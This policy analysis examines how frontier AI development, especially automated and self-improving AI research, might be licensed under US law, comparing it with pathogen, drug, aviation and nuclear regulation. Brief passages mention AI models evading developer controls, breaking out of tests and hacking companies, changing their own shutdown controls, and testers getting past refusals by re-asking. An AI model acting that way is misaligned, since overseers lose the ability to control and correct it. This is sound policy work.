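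*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, examined whether, without a new law, the government could license AI chips and the creation and release of frontier models. It concluded that the government could not, but described existing powers that could each provide part of that authority.

The memorandum ranks the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress renews every few years, as the most useful. President Biden used it to make developers report on their training runs, security and test results, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A president could go further and use the act's power to allocate scarce materials as a partial license, for example by reserving advanced chips for companies that met safety conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold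 War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the act to get masks and ventilators made rather than to restrict what companies could make.

Export controls already require licenses to sell advanced chips to China. "Export" legally includes showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States, so if the Commerce Department controlled model weights, a lab might need a license before its foreign researchers could work with them. The department can also act quickly. In August 2022 it imposed a license requirement on some of Nvidia's chips by letter, effective immediately. However, the rules generally exempt software that a company publishes, and they don't cover an American company whose American staff let AI agents do its research.

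The other powers are weaker. The government could write safety conditions into its contracts, but companies could decline them. The Federal Trade Commission could sue over reckless development as an unfair business practice, as it has over poor data security. In some privacy settlements, it has required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. A 1934 communications law lets the president shut down certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and "devices" might include data centers, but no president has ever used this power.

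The memorandum puts the select agent program last. The 2002 law requires the health department to set security measures that keep listed agents away from terrorists and other criminals. On an extremely broad reading, those measures could include controls on AI models that help people make a listed pathogen, and the department might be able to license specialized models for drug discovery or gene editing. But the clause comes under a heading about transfers of agents, and the department has used it only for transfers. According to the memorandum, courts would probably reject an AI license based on this clause alone. Even the broadest reading would not cover most automated AI research, because a system that designs its successor does not, by doing so, help anyone obtain a listed agent.

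*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concluded that Congress would have to act. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political importance, and licensing frontier AI would surely be such a matter. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A statute that clearly covered only the release of models would therefore be a risky basis for regulating their development.

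### Whether a model is speech

A company that could not get a license might argue that the government was censoring it. American courts first faced this argument over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and challenged a rule that required a government license to publish it. A federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999, but Mark and Scher read its opinion as not protecting object code, the version that a machine runs. The appeals court's ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

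In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Researchers can read and discuss an algorithm, whereas weights are billions of numbers that direct a computer and mean nothing to a reader. The Institute for Law and AI's memorandum makes the same argument more cautiously. Mark and Scher both work for organizations concerned with AI risk, and their paper openly favors regulation, so the opposing argument deserves consideration.

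The argument that a ban on publishing model weights restricts expression, even if nobody can read the weights, can start from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down limits on the sale of pharmacy records and described the creation and dissemination of information as speech. Those records, like weights, are not prose. Researchers exchange weights to study them, retrain them and check each other's results, much as they exchange data. Developers also decide what a model should say about contested subjects, and training puts those decisions into the weights.

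Courts could take a middle course. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did. Under that test, the government needed a substantial interest and a rule that did not restrict much more speech than necessary. If courts treated model weights the same way, a licensing law backed by good evidence of danger could survive.

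A license for automated AI research or autonomous self-modification should be easier to defend than one for publishing weights, because starting a training run is mainly conduct rather than speech. Similarly, under the select agent program, CDC can refuse permission for an experiment but doesn't review the paper a scientist writes afterward.

### What prior approval would have to satisfy

The government would face a much harder case if it also controlled what AI researchers publish. Mark and Scher consider a system in which agencies could classify AI research, including research by private companies. Scientists would then need permission to publish a classified training method, which Mark and Scher call a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume such restraints to be unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

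The precedent cited for keeping training methods secret is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 a judge relied on the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The case for suppressing a training method would usually be weaker than for a bomb design, because the harm would depend on what someone later built with it, and the government would find it hard to prove that the harm was immediate.

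Mark and Scher also describe how physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, began withholding results voluntarily in 1940. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Secrecy may well have mattered, but the physicists chose it themselves, so the episode doesn't show whether a court would have enforced it.

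By contrast, Mark and Scher call a license to release a model an administrative prior restraint, and they expect courts to allow it if the procedure is fair. The best-known standard for a fair procedure comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. If the board refused a film, it had to go to court and prove its case, rather than leaving that to the cinema, and the court had to review the refusal promptly.

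The select agent program's procedures would fail that test if they were applied to speech. The program has no deadline for decisions, approval of new laboratory space has taken a year or more, and a laboratory that loses its registration has to bring the appeal itself. A law that used these procedures to control the publication of model weights would be vulnerable in court. Short deadlines and quick judicial review would remove much of the risk.

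### What a company is owed before a refusal

The Constitution also requires fair procedures before the government takes someone's liberty or property. Mark and Scher regard this as a minor risk for a licensing law, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

The advice matters because courts generally protect a license holder more than an applicant. A company that had spent a billion dollars on a training run under a valid license could reasonably demand notice, the evidence against it and a hearing before losing that license, while one applying to begin could demand less. If the law left the starting point vague, a developer might argue that it already had a right to train because its data center was half built.

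Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give a license holder a written warning and time to fix the problem before suspending or revoking the license. The Act makes an exception where public safety requires faster action. An AI regulator would need that exception, since AI agents can do a great deal during a notice period, but it should hold a hearing soon after it suspends or revokes a license.

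Mark and Scher worry more about speed. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and respond to comments before the rule takes effect, and the technology may have changed by then. CDC avoided this delay in 2021 by listing hybrid coronaviruses through an interim rule. Congress could explicitly let an AI regulator issue interim rules too, with an expiry date so that they don't become permanent by default.

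### The proposals

Most of the proposals are less than three months old. The table shows the main ones.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who evaluates | Who could stop the work | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Independent organizations | Commerce Department | New Senate bill, December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Set safety standards for models, including those used only internally, and allow limits on development | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft, December 2 |
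| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Have models evaluated, without binding federal safety standards, and allow dangerous ones to be blocked | Independent organizations | Commerce Department | Revised House bill |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban self-improving models until an agency approves, and license training and deployment | Auditors inside each lab, who report to the agency | A new federal agency | Announced in September |
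| Sanders and Casar bill | Ban superintelligence permanently | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same department | Unveiled September 23 |
| Anthropic's draft | Allow a model to be blocked if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A court, at the government's request | Under revision since October |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker) | Cap the computing power that large labs use for self-improvement | Independent verifiers | California's emergency services office | Introduced December 7 |
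| McNerney bills | Pause self-improving AI temporarily, and require constant human oversight | Outside evaluators | The state | Introduced December 7 |

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so even the newest will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, which should help the sponsors, nearly all of whom are Democrats or vote with them. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican backing any of the three most detailed bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan. That version would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised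 version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

The MONITOR Act creates a true license, but only for releasing a model, much like a drug approval. It would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. Adam Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas. Such monitors could notice risky internal research, but that would not by itself give them the power to refuse permission for it.

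The revised FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let a company proceed unless the government intervenes, so neither creates a license. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research would almost never meet this standard, because its worst risks build up over several generations of models and are not imminent at any one step.

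**Licensing an activity.** Ro Khanna's proposal is closest to the select agent program. It would license the training and deployment of models, which resembles registration. It would also ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. This ban resembles the rule on restricted experiments. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports these details from a summary that Khanna shared with CNBC.

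Khanna's penalties are also the harshest. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal charges, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. The law would need very careful wording, because an engineer may have to turn off a faulty monitor to repair it. The ambiguity of "recursive self-improvement" would also matter even more in a criminal law than in a licensing rule.

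Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban superintelligence, with a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban would avoid the risk of a flawed approval procedure, but someone would have to be able to tell when a system was about to become superintelligent, and automated research below that threshold would need other rules.

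Two older Senate efforts may still shape the outcome. In September, negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, whose text appears on congress.wiki, would require the government to test advanced systems and then use the results to recommend licensing requirements. It lists automated AI development among the behaviors to summarize. Gathering evidence first is sensible but would delay a license by years.

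### The SAFE draft's limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act could control research more than the MONITOR Act would, even though it does not require a license for research. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Using a new model to automate research within a company would presumably count as internal deployment, so the tests could come before that research began. To cover systems that modify themselves, the law would have to treat a substantially altered version as a new deployment.

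The draft also gives CAISI two unusual powers over development. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The limit on capabilities restricts the right thing, but it has the same measurement problems as a capability trigger for a license, and a company could exceed it by accident.

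Inputs such as chips and training compute are easier to count in advance. But a limit on training compute alone would miss the main effect of automated research, which is to find better methods. Suppose CAISI held training compute to the threefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example of a normal year, and AI researchers made algorithms 27 times as efficient instead of three times. The gain would be

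3 × 27 = 81

which is what Anthropic would count as doubled progress, and the company would have stayed within its limit. CAISI would need to limit the computing power that goes into research experiments too.

The effect of a human oversight requirement would depend on the "specified levels". CAISI might ask only that an executive sign off on each large training run, which every lab could do immediately and which would achieve almost nothing. Or it might require a person to review each change that an AI system makes to its successor's training, with regular checks that reviewers catch planted faults. That would stop fully automated research and slow down much of the rest, but it would probably end up in court, where CAISI would have to give reasons for the level it had chosen. An explicit grant of power from Congress would help CAISI defend that choice.

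Unlike a license, these powers would not require a company to get approval before starting work. Under the SAFE draft, a company could automate its research until CAISI told it to stop or set a limit, whereas a laboratory may not begin a restricted experiment until CDC approves it. If the regulator were too overworked to act, the AI research could proceed but the laboratory experiment could not.

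### The 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues say most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, and they call this delay the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

If Congress passed the bill at the end of June 2027, most of its rules would apply from the end of December 2028. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of its use together bring a ninefold gain each year. At that rate, the gain over those 18 months would be 27-fold (9^1.5), and at double the pace of progress it would be 729-fold. These figures don't measure danger, but they give an idea of how different the models might be by the time the first standards applied to them.

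The delay is not unusual for a new regulator, though. After the select agent law passed, laboratories had 17 months to register or stop work, and the FBI still did not finish its background checks in time. An AI regulator could hardly write standards, hire evaluators and place them inside companies in six months.

Congress could have the simplest duties take effect first. The 2002 law gave laboratories about three months to tell the government which listed agents they held, long before the full rules applied. An AI law could likewise give developers 90 days to name their most capable models and describe any automated research they were doing. These reports would also make the early emergency power more useful. Without them, the commerce secretary would have to decide whether to halt a model while knowing little beyond what its developer chose to share and the results of voluntary tests.

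### California's bills

California may act sooner. On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The labs would publish monthly reports on their computing use, and independent verifiers would check the reports.

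The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that if progress became fast enough to threaten security or developers' control over their systems, the office could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, and make labs use part of their computing power to reduce risks.

A cap on computing power is easier to enforce than a cap on capabilities, because data centers record what their chips are doing. But if the cap is set as a share of a lab's computing power, the research it limits can grow with the lab. A lab allowed to use 10 percent of its chips for self-improvement could use 10,000 if it had 100,000 chips, and 30,000 if it grew to 300,000, unless the office lowered the percentage. A lab in sixth place would have no cap until it overtook one of the top five.

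State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill would instead temporarily pause the development of recursively self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A pause is simpler than Becker's system, but its effect depends on how the bill defines self-improvement and what has to happen before the pause ends.

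A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, well before most of the SAFE draft could. Congress could still override it. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' September draft would override some state AI laws, but the MONITOR Act, SAFE draft and revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stronger ones.

### Objections, and the case of open weights

Critics have attacked Anthropic's draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company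 later agreed to revise part of the text. The critics dislike that the draft makes the government prove its case to a judge, but a law with this requirement is the kind most likely to survive a free-speech challenge. Congress could keep the requirement and lower the threshold the government has to meet.

The sponsors of stronger bills face the opposite complaint, that they would give officials too much power over a private industry. In a November statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs replied that "no industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. She said the emergency power was for serious and immediate dangers. Maloy stressed that companies would get clear rules. That reply is stronger for the safety standards than for the limits on growth, which CAISI would set later and could change.

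Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise harder objections. A company that runs its model on its own computers can repair a safeguard or shut the model down if ordered to, but a developer cannot do either to copies that others have downloaded. It would therefore have to show before release that the model would stay safe even after strangers had retrained it. Few strong models could pass this test, and critics of licensing fear that it would end open release and leave the technology to a few large companies. The best reply is that a mistake with open weights is permanent, which is a reason for stricter review before release.

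Some of the proposed duties would fit open-weight developers especially badly. Khanna wants standards for kill switches, but developers cannot shut off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. He would also require developers to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability included harm from versions other people had altered, a university that published a model could face claims for years over changes it never made. Congress could end the original developer's liability once someone else substantially retrained the model, unless the developer had ignored a known danger.

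A license for automated research would avoid much of this dispute because it would cover how a developer does its research, not how it distributes the result. A university could publish a model's weights without the license if people had designed and trained the model. Anyone who downloaded the weights and set the model to improve itself would need a license, but the regulator might not know that this person existed. No American law could require a developer abroad to get one. To address foreign competition, Khanna proposes seeking enforceable agreements with China and other countries, backed by export controls. Negotiating those agreements would take longer than passing any of these bills.

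## Differences between pathogens and AI that limit the model

Careful drafting can ease some of the problems that arise because AI differs from pathogens, such as how to define automated research or vet an AI agent. But it cannot make model weights harder to copy, reduce the money at stake, bind developers abroad, slow the models down or stop others from reproducing them more cheaply.

### Copies that nobody can recall

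Pathogens copy themselves, but AI model weights are easier to copy and move. Keeping a culture alive and pure takes skill, and someone has to carry it out of the building. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the copy works exactly like the original.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model or repair its safeguards, and no inspector could count the copies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again. Developers also build new models from published ones, and have made more than 170,000 from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

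Registering laboratories also doesn't give complete control over pathogens. In 2002 scientists in New York assembled live poliovirus from DNA ordered by mail. A Canadian team later did the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. The select agent program covers DNA that can produce a listed virus, but the genetic sequences of many of these viruses are public, and nobody can recall those either. The remaining protection is that turning a sequence into a virus takes equipment, materials and expertise.

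AI weights are cheap to copy but expensive to run, which offers some protection after a model is released. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. Someone who downloads a model like this can ask it questions on rented chips, but running thousands of copies as a research team takes a data center. After a release, a regulator therefore has to rely on whoever supplies the computing power, much as biosecurity relies partly on DNA companies to check their orders.

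How much a license can achieve also depends on how soon an open model matches the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, counting from when a Claude model had reached the same score. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows every day until the next open release, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026.

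Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. AISI found that on short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compared 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

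None of these studies measured the ability to do AI research, and all compared open models with publicly available closed ones. The models that companies use internally may be further ahead. Even so, if open releases continued, a license would probably keep a dangerous ability inside a few companies for less than a year. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a few months is enough to fix many software flaws. The gap is much less useful against a danger that has no quick fix. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

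### Competition for revenue

Universities, governments and nonprofits run most of the laboratories registered to work with select agents. Their scientists compete for grants and publications, and a laboratory that skips a precaution might finish a paper sooner. Frontier AI developers compete for far more money. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by August 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

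The effect on compliance is easy to see in a simple model. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose that skipping a required review lets a company release a model a month early, that this is worth $500 million, and that the regulator catches one violation in five. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the company, but even the European Union's maximum fine would be just under $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue. Companies also care about their reputations and their staff, many of whom worry about safety, but a law should not depend on those concerns to prevent violations.

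Suspension is a large enough penalty, but it may be too large because of the time a company would lose. After its suspension, the Army's institute at Fort Detrick took eight months to return to full operation, but it could then study the same diseases as before. If a frontier developer stopped all research for eight months, open models would probably overtake its best public model, since the leading open model is only about three months behind. That risk would give a regulator another reason to hesitate before suspending a developer.

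Drug companies also have billions at stake, yet they try to please their regulator. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so its profits depend on future approvals, and a good reputation with the regulator can make approval more likely and faster. An AI developer that needed approval for each major research project would have the same incentive. The regulator could then respond to minor violations by examining the developer's next application more closely, which would be a harsher penalty than a trivial fine but a milder one than a ruinous suspension.

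A regulator can hold a company to its promises only while it still has something the company wants. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26, according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell. An AI regulator should therefore require the important tests before it grants permission. It could also face a worse problem that drug regulators do not. If a company believed that its next system would put it permanently ahead of its competitors, the prospect of future approvals would no longer restrain it.

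A license can work in a commercial industry, but the select agent program is a poor model for the penalties such a license should carry. The program rarely punishes anyone, and it depends heavily on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Frontier AI developers would have much stronger reasons than laboratories not to report theirs.

### Developers outside the United States

A US license would not bind Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and it could help foreign competitors if it slowed American companies. Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries with looser rules might attract laboratories and data centers.

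International agreements do not yet fill this gap. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled talks for November. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention limits on development. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

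The Paris Call of November 9 covers civilian AI more directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, and the text supports outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration states that no single country or company can manage all the risks (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

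Pathogen rules offer some hope, because countries adopted similar controls without a treaty on laboratory licenses. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires countries to control related materials, but neither requires a particular license. The first American list came from the Australia Group's export list, which also shapes Canada's. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, Canada's strictest rules apply to agents that are both on the Australia Group's list and in Canada's higher risk groups.

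The agreement extends little beyond the most dangerous agents, which account for only 0.2 percent of the laboratory work that Canada regulates. The American program does not license most of the rest. Britain takes a different approach and requires a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen. Drug rules converged more fully. Europe long had weaker standards than the United States but later raised them toward the American level.

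AI may not follow either example. A country gains little from careless anthrax research, but one that allowed unrestricted AI research might gain an economic or military lead. Carpenter and Ezell think common rules matter more for AI than for medicine because harm from a model can spread easily across borders.

A US license would still cover the developers most likely to reach a new ability first, because the leading closed models are American. It is therefore worth having even without an international agreement, but without one the regulator can't hold developers back for long. American companies would stay ahead through a delay of weeks to fix a safety problem, but probably not through a halt of a year. Governments can also test foreign models once their weights are public, though by then anyone can download a dangerous one. CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and judged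 it well below the newest frontier models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2, according to Aspen Digital.

### Rules that change more slowly than models

The latest review of the select agent list began before OpenAI published GPT-3, and its changes took effect about two years after ChatGPT was released. The review added nothing to the list, so the delay did little harm to public safety, but a similar delay for AI would make the rules almost useless.

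Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and versions 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 over the following 11 months, an average of 82 days apart, according to Epoch AI's list of release dates. At that pace, about 21 releases would have come out during the latest review of the select agent list, and 13 would come out during a three-year registration.

Many of these releases were modest updates, so counting them exaggerates the problem. Ability is a better guide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the length of task AI systems can complete had been doubling about every seven months. Over two years, the legal interval between reviews of the select agent list, that comes to

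2^(24/7) ≈ 11 times

Mozilla's more recent estimate for closed models is a doubling every 5.5 months, which gives about 21 times.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite research that found biosecurity policy the slowest to change of all life-science regulation, perhaps because Congress wrote so much of it into law. But a rule doesn't always need to change when the technology does. Britain regulates the act of genetically modifying an organism, and its regulator expects the definitions to keep covering most synthetic biology for the foreseeable future. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect, though, that even these broad rules don't cover experiments that make a virus more dangerous by passing it repeatedly from host to host, without engineering its genes.

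One proposal would adapt the National Research Council's idea of a "yellow flag" to AI. After a model turned out to have a dangerous ability, evaluators would look for earlier behavior or training choices that seemed to predict it, and record these in a database. A later project that shared those features would face more questions or stricter precautions. The regulator could update the database in days, because a flag would not make anything illegal. The regulator would have to keep some tests secret, since someone malicious could use them to train a model to be as dangerous as possible.

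A good license could handle the speed of AI development better than the other differences from pathogens. Case-by-case approval, like CDC's review of restricted experiments, can take account of what the regulator learned last month. AI licensing should not copy the select agent program's fixed list or three-year certificate. Learning from mistakes would still be a problem. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, often in response to disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the worst AI disasters might leave no way to recover and improve the rules.

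### Falling compute needs

A license aimed at a few large companies assumes that only large companies can do the work. Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, then the time for a 100-fold fall is

log(100) / log(r) years

Nobody knows r precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. MIRI, an institute that works on AI risk, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. That measure is the most relevant to small groups trying to catch up, but the result depends partly on how the analysis weights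 each level.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2 years |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 1.2 years |
| MIRI | 60 times | 1.1 years |

If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in ControlAI's proposal, would cost about $14 million. After a 100-fold fall, a developer could get the same ability for about $140,000, which a start-up or a university group could afford. Epoch AI's best guess is that the fall would take two years.

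The most promising objection is that these gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the improvement came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms might reduce the computation needed by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000. This may reassure a regulator worried about hobbyists, but a $140,000 run is ten million times larger than that tiny run. The study also trained only small models and extrapolated to larger ones, so it is weak evidence about runs near the threshold.

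Small groups can also take shortcuts. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. An even simpler shortcut is to download an open model and let it experiment on itself, without a large training run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods help everyone equally, a group with a fixed budget falls about five times further behind the largest developers in effective compute each year, even as its own models improve. Automated research also needs compute for experiments, so a small group with a capable model may still be unable to make fast progress, though Epoch AI considers the evidence for this shaky.

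Licensing only the largest AI developers protects the public from some dangers better than others. It keeps much of its value if the worry is that one developer's AI will improve itself far beyond everyone else's, because the largest companies matter most in that case. But small groups will eventually reach any ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as designing a pathogen, however far ahead the leaders are. The regulator could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to register more and more organizations. The select agent program had 230 registered organizations in 2024, and even that number strains a system of site visits.

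### Aviation, drug and nuclear licensing

Aviation certification handles rapid change better than select agent regulation does. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a version for AI in which a developer needs authorization before it trains a large model. During training, the regulator and the developer agree on requirements for that model and a test for each one. The requirements can therefore change with every model, without a new regulation. The paper cites aviation's safety record, but it predates the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people. The comparison is weakest after approval, because an aircraft design stays fixed until its maker applies to change it, while a model that modifies itself can change without an application. *Certified Safe* also lists unauthorized use inside the company, where automated research happens, among its main challenges.

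Drug approval fits commercial competition best, because companies need the regulator's approval repeatedly, and they need it to test a new drug on people as well as to sell it. But drug regulators can draw on trials with thousands of patients and long experience of what tends to go wrong, such as liver damage. An AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophic failures, and a self-improving model could change before a long trial ended.

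Nuclear licensing is a poor model for controlling weights, but a better one for controlling the chips that run them. Enriched uranium cannot be copied, so inspectors can measure it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency does so around the world under a treaty. A country could similarly count advanced chips and inspect large data centers, and these inspections would also help with foreign developers if other countries agreed to them. This approach would become less effective as compute needs fell, because a regulator would have to track ever smaller clusters of chips. Nuclear inspectors don't face a similar problem, because the amount of material needed for a bomb has not been shrinking severalfold every year.
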